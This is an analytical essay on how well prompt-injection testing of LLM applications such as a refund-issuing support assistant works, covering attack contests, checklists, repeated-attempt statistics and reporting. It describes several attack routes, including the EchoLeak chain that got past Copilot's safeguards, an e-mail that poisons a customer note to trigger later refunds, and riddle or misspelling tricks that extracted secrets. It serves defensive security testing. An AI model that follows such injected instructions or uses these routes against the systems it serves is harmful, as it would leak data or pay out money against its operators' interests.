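Defenders of fixed tests can fairly object that the most alarming results come from attackers with exceptional resources. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power, and say they wanted to know whether a defense can be broken, not how hard it is to break. A less determined attacker, such as a customer seeking an undeserved refund, may give up after three emails. The attackers limited to 15 rounds did far worse than those in the table above, although the two experiments used different scenarios and mostly different models.

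Contest data support the objection to some extent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a joint paper by the AI security company Gray Swan, CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, reports on a public competition that Gray Swan hosted. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the earlier contest run by Nasr and colleagues, fewer than 1% of submissions beat GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, though 44% beat Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same defense.

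But a low success rate per attempt protects a product only if something limits how many attempts an attacker can make. A rate of 0.5% is one success in 200 tries, and a thief can write a program to send 200 e-mails. In the AgentDojo scenarios where the search attack succeeded, the median number of tries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defense. An outsider would probably need more, because the search program had access to the target's outputs and, when it attacked a detector, the detector's confidence score. Against the support assistant, the thief sees only the replies, and a company that monitors its e-mail might notice the attempts and block the sender.

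Ordinary attackers can also copy what skilled ones discover. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that contestants in the 464-participant competition found at least one successful attack on every model, and that some families of attack worked across many models and scenarios. Once someone publishes such an attack, other attackers can use it without repeating the search. Guides can then list it too, subject to the publication delay.

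These experiments don't measure how often real customers or criminals adapt their attacks on deployed products. Relatively few prompt injection incidents have been recorded, which slightly favors the defenders, although companies may not detect or report every case. The experiments should worry a buyer most when anyone can reach the product, retrying is easy, and a successful attack can make money, as with an assistant that issues refunds by e-mail. They matter less for an internal tool that reads only documents written by a company's own staff.

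### What old attacks are still good for

A fixed attack set is much better at finding weaknesses than at ruling them out. AgentDojo's old template succeeded in 30% of the scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defense and in 35% against Llama. A tester with no skill at inventing attacks would have found serious problems in an afternoon by running it. Fixes for known attacks are also worth having. Even Nasr and colleagues, who beat every detector they tried, say that detectors can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

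CAISI likewise treats public test frameworks as a foundation for security research. Its staff spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo and extending it, then published the improvements. They also added new malicious tasks, such as downloading and running a program from an untrusted address, and often got the agent to carry them out.

Jain and colleagues provide some evidence on which old attacks to keep as regression tests. They saved the inputs from 62 successful contests and replayed them three times against each of the three defending models. The replays succeeded in 67% of trials against the model the attack had originally beaten, but only 12% against the other two.

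A company has good reason to save the attacks that worked on its own product instead of relying on a public collection. It should run each one several times, since about a third of the replays failed even against the same model. If a saved attack stops working after a fix, the tester should try rewording it before concluding that the weakness is gone.

Results from a borrowed set of attacks may depend more on the model the attacks came from than on the product under test. In the replay experiment, attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 also beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but attacks that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. CAISI reports the same pattern from the competition, where attacks on the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. The competition's organizers have published 95 successful attacks on Qwen, none of which worked on any closed-source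 model. A tester who ran only those 95 against a product built on Claude Opus 4.5 would probably report no successful attacks, although contestants had broken that model too.

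## How checklists direct a tester's time and attention

Even a current, well-chosen checklist can make a test worse if completing it takes up the hours in which the tester would have found other problems. Critics call this box-ticking, and they blame incentives that affect even skilled and honest testers. A client can easily see that five of 80 boxes are blank, but not that the tester never considered whether the support assistant would issue a hundred small refunds. Testers who want the client to accept the report and hire them again next year therefore have more reason to complete the checklist than to investigate a hunch.

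### Why effort moves to the measured task

The standard model of this problem comes from economics. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over tying teachers' pay to students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach the narrower skills on the tests.

In the model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. For the support assistant's tester, let *c* be the hours spent on the checklist and *o* the hours spent on open-ended attacks. The client can count completed checks but can't measure the quality of the open-ended work. If the tester receives a base payment *b* plus a reward *a* for each completed check, the tester chooses *c* and *o* to maximize

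*a* × (checks completed in *c* hours) + *b* − (cost to the tester of working *c* + *o* hours).

An hour of either kind of work is equally tiring, so the tester's effort depends only on the total hours. Moving an hour from open-ended work to the checklist therefore raises the reward without adding effort. As long as *a* is above zero and some checks remain, the tester does no open-ended work. The full model also includes the worker's dislike of uncertain pay, but the result holds without it.

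If *a* is zero, the tester gains nothing by favoring the checklist and is willing to divide the hours as the client asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed payment is best when the job is worthless without the unmeasured task. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a remodeling contractor finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail.

Few clients pay testers for each check they complete, so in the tester's case *a* stands for whatever depends on completing the checklist, such as prompt payment or a repeat contract. Even old attacks find real weaknesses, so a test with no open-ended work still has some value, and the proof about fixed pay doesn't fully apply.

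A checklist also differs from piecework in that it ends. After the 80th box, the tester earns nothing more by checking and can spend any remaining hours on other attacks. The two kinds of work may even help each other. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that rewarding a measured task is more worthwhile when doing it makes the unmeasured task easier, and a tester who has spent two days sending the assistant awkward e-mails has learned a lot about how it responds.

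The model is theoretical, and the evidence cited for it comes from other fields, such as how electronics firms organize their sales forces, so applying it to AI security testers is an inference. Whether a checklist crowds out open-ended work in a particular test depends largely on how much time the tester has left after completing it.

### Twenty-one minutes a check

Suppose the support assistant's tester spends the last of the five days writing the report. The other four days, at seven hours each, leave 28 hours for testing. If the 80 checks take up all 28 hours, the tester has 21 minutes per check to set it up, write the e-mail, read the reply, decide whether it counts as a failure and save the evidence. At 15 minutes each, the checks take 20 hours and leave eight hours for open-ended work.

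Eight hours is enough to pursue an idea or two, but it is easily lost. Spending one more minute on each of the 80 checks uses 80 minutes of it. If six checks each turn up something odd that needs another hour, only two hours remain. If the client instead adds 20 checks of 15 minutes each, three hours remain.

A tester who is short of time can also rush each check, which may do more harm than skipping a few. In the earlier example, the thief learned most from the one e-mail that got a request for an order number instead of a refusal. A rushed tester will probably record that reply as a pass, since no refund went out, and move on to the next check.

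Testing guides don't always help testers decide what to leave out. *Timeboxed Penetration Testing*, an article by Pulse Security, a company that sells tests, says that none of the seven phases in the Penetration Testing Execution Standard explains what to test first when time is short, and that the payment-card industry's guidance has the same gap. Both guides cover conventional penetration testing, in which a client hires someone to attack its systems. OWASP's list for LLM applications ranks its risks, but the ranking is for applications in general, and a tester may reasonably want a different order for an application that pays out money.

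### Weaknesses that matter only in combination

A checklist with one box for each weakness also leads the tester to look for weaknesses one at a time. Suppose the support assistant keeps a note on every customer. One check tests whether an e-mail can get the assistant to give an undeserved refund, and another tests whether a customer can change someone else's note. The assistant passes both. But a thief can send one e-mail that gets "manager approved refunds" written into the thief's own note, and a second e-mail a week later that asks for the money. The assistant pays because it treats the note as the shop's own record.

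Nobody can test every combination of weaknesses. Eighty checks form 3,160 pairs, and testing each pair for 15 minutes would take 790 hours, or about 113 testing days, without covering any combinations of three. Most pairs would not be worth testing, but choosing the few that are takes someone who understands how this particular assistant works, and that understanding is hard to record in a checkbox.

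Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that components can each be secure and still be vulnerable together. They add that a secure system can contain insecure components if the right controls surround them. A failed check on one component therefore does not prove that the whole application is unsafe.

*EchoLeak* (2025) describes a real example of safeguards failing in sequence. A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's e-mail and documents, let an outsider extract confidential data by sending an e-mail, without the recipient clicking on anything. The attack evaded a filter for injected instructions, then a step that removes links from Copilot's output, and finally a rule about which sites could receive requests. The rule failed because it allowed a Microsoft service that could pass the data on. Aim Labs found the flaw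 and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it on its servers in May 2025. Analysts found no sign that anyone had used it in a real attack.

A tester could plausibly have tried a familiar input on each of those safeguards and recorded three passes, but this is speculation. Although EchoLeak shows how an attack can combine weaknesses, it isn't evidence that a checklist led anyone to overlook them.

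Catalogs of flaws can also lose the sequence of steps. GCVE's public vulnerability database entry *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) is titled "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability." A check based only on that title would leave out the sequence, which is what a tester most needs to know.

Still, a list can include a combined attack once somebody has described it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024. That attack also started with an e-mail and sent private data out through a link, although the user had to click the link. A test case based on it could state the attacker's goal, such as getting confidential data out by e-mail, and let the tester choose the route. Such a case would take far longer than 21 minutes, so a list of them would have to contain far fewer than 80 cases.

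### What a refusal leaves untested

When the support assistant refuses an undeserved refund, the tester learns how the model responded to that request, but not whether the payment service would have blocked the refund if the model had agreed. An advisory in SC Media argues that this is a general fault in AI security testing, because a model may decline a request even when the system around it would permit the access or the tool call.

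Like the AI Exchange, it recommends testing those controls directly by simulating a model that cooperates with the attacker. In a system that retrieves documents, the tester would check that the search function doesn't pass the model any files the user has no right to see. Otherwise, the model may receive a confidential file and decline to quote from it.

Testers have an incentive to stop at the refusal. It is enough to complete the checklist item, and testing the payment service may require access that the client didn't include in the scope. But this gap is a fault in particular checks, and a better checklist could close it, since a permission rule usually gives a clear and repeatable answer. SC Media calls for more structure, with test cases and evidence for each control, so that an auditor can see which controls held. The advisory gives no figures on how often tests stop at the refusal.

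*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, by Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, would widen testing much further. It divides red teaming into a "micro" level, which probes the model, and a "macro" level, which covers a system's whole life from proposal to retirement. At the macro level, the team asks whether the problem needs AI at all, how the parts might interact unexpectedly, and what users might do that the designers didn't plan for. For instance, the team might ask why the support assistant needs the power to issue refunds when it could draft them for a human to approve. A tester working through 80 checks on the finished product isn't prompted to ask this, though limiting the assistant to drafts could remove more risk than any filter.

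Published work tends to fit the pattern Majumdar and colleagues describe. Sinha and colleagues report a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on conventional cyber red teaming. All the AI papers attacked an AI component, but none reported scanning the wider system or exploiting ordinary software. None of the cyber papers attacked an AI component. Papers are an imperfect guide to commercial practice because researchers tend to write up what is new.

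Majumdar and colleagues don't measure whether their broader approach finds more flaws. It also needs people from several departments working from the start of a project, which a tester who arrives for five days before launch can't provide. They don't oppose lists. They say companies could structure and automate much of what companies now call red teaming, but the researchers want to reserve the term for the more critical kind of thinking.

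### How people and programs find flaws

People who argue for open-ended testing assume that good testers find flaws by judgment rather than by following a procedure. Votipka and colleagues (2018) examined this for ordinary software by interviewing 25 software testers and "white-hat" hackers, who look for flaws with permission, often for a reward. According to the abstract, the two groups followed similar processes but got different results, largely because they differed in experience and security knowledge.

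This only partly supports the critics. If both groups follow much the same steps, a written procedure probably isn't what holds the weaker testers back. But a list can't replace the experience that lets a hacker recognize that an odd reply could lead to an attack. The study is small, relies on self-reports, and predates LLM applications.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a much larger data set, which at first seems to support systematic testing over inspiration. The data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. The challenges ran on Crucible, a practice site owned by the researchers' company, Dreadnode. In most of them, users had to get protected information out of a system built on a language model. They could type their attacks into a chat window or write a program to send them.

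The researchers classified sessions as manual or automated using simple rules, a statistical classifier and two language models as judges. Users who attempted a challenge with only manual attacks eventually solved it 47.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for those who used any automation. Among those who used automation, the success rate was 76.9% for automation alone and 63.1% for a mix of both methods.

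Manual attacks had the higher success rate in five of the 30 challenges. The last column below is an estimate from the paper's rounded percentages.

| Challenge | Task | Manual success | Automated success | Users who automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| extractor | Get the model to reveal protected knowledge | 33% | 27% | about 15 |
| librarian | Reach protected data through a model that queries a database | 41% | 25% | about 4 |
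| squeeze2 | Recover a secret despite a limit on output length | 57% | 50% | about 6 |
| squeeze3 | Recover a secret despite a limit on output length | 9% | 0% | about 2 |
| whatistheflag3 | Extract a secret from the system prompt | 51% | 50% | about 13 |

The table includes too few automated attempts to show much about which tasks suit people. The researchers suggest that manual work does better on challenges that require creative reasoning, but similar tasks gave opposite results. In popcorn, another challenge with a database, 11 of about 22 users who automated succeeded, and none of the roughly four who worked by hand did.

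The overall gap of 22 percentage points also has problems. Users chose their own method, and those who could write an attack program may have been more skilled to begin with. Mulla and colleagues note that people have more reason to automate when a challenge is hard. Automated sessions also averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual ones. Some of that difference comes from the sorting rules, which labeled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual. Many of the challenges also used older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

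When people succeeded, they were faster, with a median time to a solution of 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation. The paper elsewhere describes this as a 5.2-fold difference, which doesn't match those medians. Either way, the comparison favors people, because a user who solves a challenge in two minutes has no reason to write a program for it.

Two of the paper's examples show each method's strengths. One user extracted a secret on the 12th try by turning the request into a riddle. In another session, a program failed 613 times before a slightly misspelled table name got the model to reveal the data. Few people would have made that many attempts, and a tester with 21 minutes couldn't have.

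Many of the automated attacks in the study adapted to the replies, so it doesn't vindicate fixed lists. But it is evidence against the idea that giving a clever tester unstructured time is always the best use of a client's money. People outperformed the search program in Nasr and colleagues' contest, but hundreds of them took part. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people come up with promising attacks and programs try the variations.

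That resembles another remedy in Holmstrom and Milgrom, who find that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. Suppose a program runs 60 of the 80 checks and each of those takes the tester two minutes. Those checks take two hours, the other 20 take five hours at 15 minutes each, and 21 hours remain for everything else. Setting up the program would take some of that time on a first engagement, but less on later ones.

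### Whether the list or the contract is at fault

If a program can free 21 hours, the main problem may be that the engagement is too short, rather than the list itself. A ten-day engagement with one day for the report gives the tester 63 hours, and the same 80 checks at 21 minutes each would leave 35 hours for open-ended work.

For *The simulated security assessment ecosystem*, a study of conventional penetration testing, Knowles, Baron and McGarr (2016) drew on 54 interviews with testing companies, their clients and the bodies that coordinate the industry. They concluded that the industry may need standards, but not mainly for practical testing methods. They found market failures at the beginning and end of engagements, which left clients with ambiguous and inconsistent services. A related report, summarized in Lancaster University's *Ethical hacking industry needs greater professional standards*,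 found that testing companies were frustrated by competitors who sold vulnerability assessments as penetration tests. A vulnerability assessment mainly looks for known weaknesses and usually costs less, so a client who can't tell the two apart may well choose the cheaper one.

These interviews are about a decade old and didn't concern AI, but the same pressures apply to the support assistant. Its maker chose five days, presumably with the price and launch date in mind, and may have left the payment service out of scope. Dropping the checklist would change none of that. It would free 28 hours of the tester's time, but the client would know even less about how the tester spent them, and a careless tester could do very little.

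The checklist is still partly responsible, because it makes a short engagement look complete. A prospective buyer who sees "80 of 80 passed" can't tell whether the tester had another 35 hours or none, so the assistant's maker, which pays for the test, has little commercial reason to buy the extra days. The price and scope cause the shortage of time, and because the contract requires only the 80 results, the tester cuts open-ended work first.

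## What a pass proves when the system's answers vary

Because the support assistant's answers vary, each of its 80 passes shows only that one attack failed once. A longer engagement would show more only if the tester used the time to repeat attacks. The rarer the successes the buyer cares about, the more repetitions are needed.

### One attempt and a hundred attempts

Let *p* be the chance that a particular e-mail gets an undeserved refund on any one try. The e-mail fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next, then *k* tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

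1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Suppose the e-mail works 2% of the time. The system passes a single check with probability 98%, but a thief who sends the e-mail 100 times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The thief has a better than even chance of succeeding after 35 e-mails.

| Chance of success on one try | Passes a single check | Succeeds within 10 tries | Succeeds within 100 tries | Succeeds within 1,000 tries |
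|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 98% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Running a check ten times would give a tester about a 90% chance of exposing an attack that succeeds on 20% of attempts, but more than an 80% chance of missing one that succeeds on 2%.

### What developers measure

Some developers report attack success rates by number of attempts in a model's system card, which describes how they tested it. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 includes tests in which Gray Swan tried indirect prompt injections in 19 scenarios and measured success after one, ten and 100 attempts. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against each of three models, but within 100 attempts the rate rose to 4.8% for Mythos 5, 6.1% for Mythos Preview and 9.6% for Opus 4.8. A tester who tried each attack once would probably have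 seen no difference between the three.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that older model in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. When VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers, including Anthropic's May 2026 card, only Anthropic's showed how success rises with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for prompt injection, and Google had published no prompt injection test.

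By July 2026, Anthropic had retired the benchmark in the June card because its models did so well on it. The replacement, also built with Gray Swan, uses 1,130 attacks that had worked across several models. Anthropic reports that a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against its own Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Within 15 attempts, the rates were 2.0% and 20.0%. Anthropic is comparing its own model with a rival's, which calls for some caution, but repeated attempts raised the success rate against both.

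These figures also show where the formula goes wrong. The last column below gives the formula's result for each one-attempt rate. The coding result in the bottom row comes from Anthropic's May 2026 card for Opus 4.8, which describes an automated attacker that made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios.

| Model and test | One attempt | Measured over more attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
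| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, replacement benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Opus 5, replacement benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 57.5% within 200 | over 99.9% |

The formula overestimates because it assumes a single value of *p*, while these tests average over scenarios that differ greatly. In the coding test, the attacker never succeeded in 17 of the 40 scenarios. In the other 23, it succeeded in about 12% of attempts on average. The attacks may also have changed between attempts, so the measured rates may not reflect repetition alone.

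An average over scenarios can therefore make a product look safer or more dangerous than it is for a particular buyer. In the July card's computer-use tests, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts. All 15 successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was 7.5%. A company whose product resembles that scenario should expect an attacker to have an even chance of succeeding within about nine attempts, while products that resemble the other 13 may face little risk from this attacker.

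Even the ranking of two models can depend on the measure. In the coding test, the attacker succeeded in 2.34% of attempts against the older Opus 4.7, a third of the rate against Opus 4.8. But it broke at least 24 of the 40 scenarios against Opus 4.7 and 23 against Opus 4.8.

### The rule of three

Call a run in which the attack fails a clean run. No number of clean runs proves that *p* is zero, but a long series makes high values of *p* implausible. If the true rate is *p*, then *n* clean runs in a row happen with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

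(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, a tester who sees 300 clean runs can say with 95% confidence that the attack works less than about 1% of the time. The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above that bound, a clean series that long would occur less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the assistant is safe.

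For 80 clean runs, one for each of 80 attacks, the bound is 3.7%, but it applies to the average success rate of the attacks. For each individual attack, the tester has one clean run, which rules out only success rates above 95%. That figure comes from the exact equation because the shortcut doesn't work for such a small number of runs.

Suppose that 79 of the 80 attacks never work and the last one works half the time. The assistant has a 50% chance of passing every check. The average success rate is about 0.6%, so the bound of 3.7% is correct, but a thief who finds the right e-mail needs two tries on average. If instead each of the 80 attacks works 2% of the time, the assistant would pass every check in about one test out of five.

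To bound one attack's success rate at 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 runs without a success. At one minute each by hand, those runs take 50 hours, but the five-day engagement has only 28 hours of testing. Covering all 80 attacks takes 240,000 runs and requires a program.

A public challenge gives a rough idea of the cost. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports that Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to e-mail his AI assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it leak a secret. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts, according to Willison, and the model usage cost $500, or about eight cents per attempt. At that price, 240,000 runs would cost $20,000. The cost for another assistant could be very different, since it depends on the model and the amount of text in each run.

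If the 6,000 attempts were independent, the rule of three puts the success rate below 0.05%, or one in 2,000. That is much stronger evidence than 80 single checks would provide. Willison still advises against relying on such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

Developers often leave out the bound when a result is perfect. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a margin of error for most rates but not for results of exactly 0% or 100%. In one set of child-safety conversations, Fable 5.1 scored 100% with no margin, while Opus 5 scored 99% with a margin of 2 points. The standard formula for a margin of error gives zero when every result is the same, which makes a perfect score look more certain than a nearly perfect one. The rule of three can be used to calculate the missing bound.

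### When a clean result is strong evidence

Some critics go further and treat clean test results as nearly worthless. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that this is an overcorrection. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company that may gain if clients consider testing worthwhile, but anyone can check the arithmetic behind the argument. The paper deals with harmful outputs from models, and its argument applies equally to attacks on the support assistant.

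Kaur compares two possible systems, a riskier one that fails at rate *p* and a safer one that fails at half that rate. A buyer starts with some odds that the system is the riskier one. A series of *n* clean runs multiplies those odds by

[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ,

which statisticians call a likelihood ratio. A ratio near 1 means that the result was almost equally likely either way and should hardly change anyone's mind. With 520 runs, the size of a widely used benchmark called AdvBench, and a risky rate of 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77. A buyer who began with a 50% suspicion that the system was the riskier one should end with about 44%.

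The same number of runs is much more informative if failures are more common. The table gives the number of clean runs Kaur requires for several purposes.

| Purpose | Risky rate of 1% | Risky rate of 0.1% | Risky rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the system is the riskier one | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Keep the chance that a system with this rate gets a clean result below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
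| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The buyer's losses determine how far the odds need to fall. If the buyer starts with even odds and considers an unsafe purchase 100 times as bad as a needless delay, only the result in the last row lowers the odds enough.

Kaur finds that 520 clean runs are strong evidence when the riskier system's failure rate is 1%, and that they carry 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. Both results favor the safer system, so this ratio doesn't tell a buyer to side with a clean test over a failure. In 520 runs, the riskier system would fail about five times and the safer one between two and three times, so a single failure is more likely to come from the safer system. The clean result shifts the odds toward the safer system by a factor of about 14, and the single failure by about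 7. The clean result outweighs a failure that points the other way only when the riskier system's failure rate is between roughly 0.13% and 0.27%.

Kaur also separates how often a system fails from whether it can fail at all. A tester can prove that a system can fail by reproducing one failure, but no number of clean runs proves that it can't. For the support assistant's maker, a working attack is worth fixing even if the average failure rate looks excellent, because a thief can keep reusing the attack.

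Still, the argument supports defenders of checklists on an important point. By Kaur's formula, the 80 single-run passes cut the odds of a 10% average success rate, compared with 5%, to about 1/76 of what they were. The odds of 5% compared with 2.5% fall to about an eighth, and those of 1% compared with 0.5% fall only to about two-thirds. The passes are therefore good evidence that attacks of this kind don't routinely succeed against the assistant, which is worth knowing about a product from an inexperienced vendor, but they are very weak evidence about rarer successes.

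It takes far more runs to compare two assistants than to put a bound on one assistant's failure rate. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% failure rate and a 0.5% one. If two vendors each report 80 clean checks, a buyer has almost no evidence about which product is safer.

Kaur concludes that clean tests can't provide enough evidence about the rarest failures. If an evaluator can do at most 100,000 independent runs, a clean result can't even halve the odds when the risky rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur says developers should then rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks. For the support assistant, such evidence could include a refund limit in the payment service's code.

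### Eighty prompts may count as fifteen

The calculations so far treat every run as a separate piece of evidence. Test writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few templates, though, and an assistant that resists one wording will probably resist a similar one. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research. If each group contains *m* similar prompts and their results have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of prompts is

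*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*].

Suppose the 80 checks come from eight templates with ten wordings each. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 80 checks are equivalent to about 42 independent ones, and the rough bound on the average success rate rises from 3.7% to 7%. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 15, and the bound rises to nearly 20%. Kaur treats these effective numbers as approximations and recommends a statistical model of the groups for a formal bound.

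The choice of what to count raises the same problem. In the July 2026 card, Anthropic reports browser tests with ten attempts in each of 129 environments. No attempt succeeded against Opus 5 when a set of safeguards called auto mode was on. Counting attempts gives 1,290 clean runs and a bound of about 0.23% on the success rate per attempt. Counting environments gives 129 clean results and a bound of about 2.3% on the share of similar environments where an attacker would succeed within ten attempts. Both numbers are correct, but a buyer who reads only the first may think the test covered ten times as many situations as it did.

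Kaur finds a similar ambiguity in Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. The company sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts produced a harmful response. Because users receive individual responses, the share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful matters too, but readers can calculate only the share of prompts that produced a harmful response.

Adaptive attacks need to be counted by campaign, because the attempts within a campaign are not independent. A tester who sends 100 e-mails, each based on the last reply, has run one campaign. In Irarrázaval's challenge, about 2,000 people made the 6,000 attempts. If each person counts as one campaign, the bound applies per person instead of per attempt and rises from 0.05% to about 0.15%.

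But a failed attack campaign can be much stronger evidence of safety than a clean run of a fixed prompt. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a skilled tester breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If that tester fails once, the odds that the system is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds as much, if unsafe systems fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. If the tester instead breaks 85% of acceptable systems, one failure cuts the odds by only a third.

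A client can judge open-ended testing by asking the tester to attack a copy of the assistant with a known weakness. If the tester doesn't find it, a clean report on the real assistant means little. Kaur calls such a system a positive control and says developers routinely build them but almost never report how often their tests succeed against these systems. The same rate for acceptable systems is harder to estimate because somebody has to establish that a system is acceptable without relying on the same test.

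Kaur's reporting template has fields for most of these numbers. Its 22 fields include the unit of testing, the exact numbers of trials and failures, the responses per prompt, the correlation within groups, the upper bound, the tester's success rate against a positive control, and the strongest claim the result supports. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harmful-response measure reported with an exact numerator and denominator, and none with the information needed to correct for similar prompts.

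A short version for the support assistant would report no successes in 80 attacks, which were drawn from eight templates and run once each. It would give an average success rate below about 7% for attacks of this kind, assuming the lower correlation, and include the caveat that the test sets no useful limit on the success rate of any single attack.

### When the bound no longer applies

Every bound applies only to inputs like those in the test. Kaur compared prompts from two public benchmarks with 9,089 real questions people had asked chatbots. By one measure of word similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other but only 0.057 against the real questions. This doesn't prove that the benchmarks are unrealistic, because attackers also write unusual prompts, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. Without such a collection, a tester would also struggle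 to show that 80 checks represent what thieves will send. Unless the tester can show this, a clean result places no limit on the success rate of other e-mails.

In the formula, *p* rises as an adaptive attacker learns, so a bound from replayed attacks applies only to an attacker who doesn't learn. The bound also assumes that the judge recognized every successful attack.

Even a bound measured with the right attacks applies only to the version of the system that was tested. In Anthropic's May 2026 card, the automated attacker succeeded in 0.46% of computer-use attempts against Opus 4.7 and 7.14% against the newer Opus 4.8, both without extra safeguards. If a vendor had upgraded such a product from 4.7 to 4.8, each attack attempt would have become about 15 times as likely to succeed, while the test report still described the older model. The rate fell back to 0.54% with Opus 5. These tests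 have only 14 scenarios, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but a buyer can't assume that a newer model is at least as resistant as the one in the report.

A change of tools can matter just as much. VentureBeat reports that prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Irarrázaval's assistant, which leaked nothing in response to 6,000 e-mails, ran on the same model. If he gave it a web browser, he could infer little from those 6,000 failures about how it would handle attacks there.

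Smaller changes can also invalidate a result. The share of successful attempts in the coding test rose from 7.03% to 17.44% when Opus 4.8's extended thinking was switched off. Irarrázaval's assistant had standing instructions never to reveal credentials or run commands in response to an e-mail, and nobody knows how much of its success depended on them. A developer who shortens such instructions to save money needs to test the system again. The support assistant's report should therefore identify the model version, settings, instructions, tools and safeguards, and the vendor should treat any change to them as a reason to rerun the tests.

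### Whether repeated runs solve the problem

Defenders of fixed tests can reply that varying answers are a solvable problem, because a program can run each check as often as the client likes. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) presents a testing framework from the University of Oulu that already lets users choose how many times to run each set of tests under the same conditions. The researchers leave the number to the user because computing power costs money.

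The reply is right about common weaknesses. Running all 80 checks ten times takes 800 runs, which would cost about $67 at the price of Irarrázaval's challenge and expose most attacks that work 20% of the time or more. A tester with an automated tool therefore has little excuse for running each check only once. The vendor could also afford to repeat the 800 runs after every change to the model or instructions.

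The case is weaker for rare successes. Eight hundred runs still leave ten for each attack, and ten clean runs only rule out success rates above about 26%. The client could spend most of the money on the few attacks that would cost it the most, for example by running a large refund request 3,000 times. Even if all 3,000 runs were clean, the success rate could still be just under 0.1%, which would give a thief who sends 1,000 e-mails about a 63% chance of success. But Anthropic notes in its July card that real attackers usually can't practice on the exact product and that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. If the support assistant's maker blocks a sender after five suspicious e-mails, an attack that works 2% of the time has about a 10% chance of succeeding before the block, although the thief may have other addresses.

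Repeating attacks also leaves fewer runs for trying different ones. With the same 800 runs, the tester could try 800 different attacks once each, which would bound their average success rate at about 0.4% but reveal almost nothing about any one of them. Running 80 attacks ten times each would measure those 80 better but leave the other 720 untested. A tester could run the existing checks 3,000 times each without trying the thief's two-step trick with the customer note.

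## How a test report becomes a promise of security

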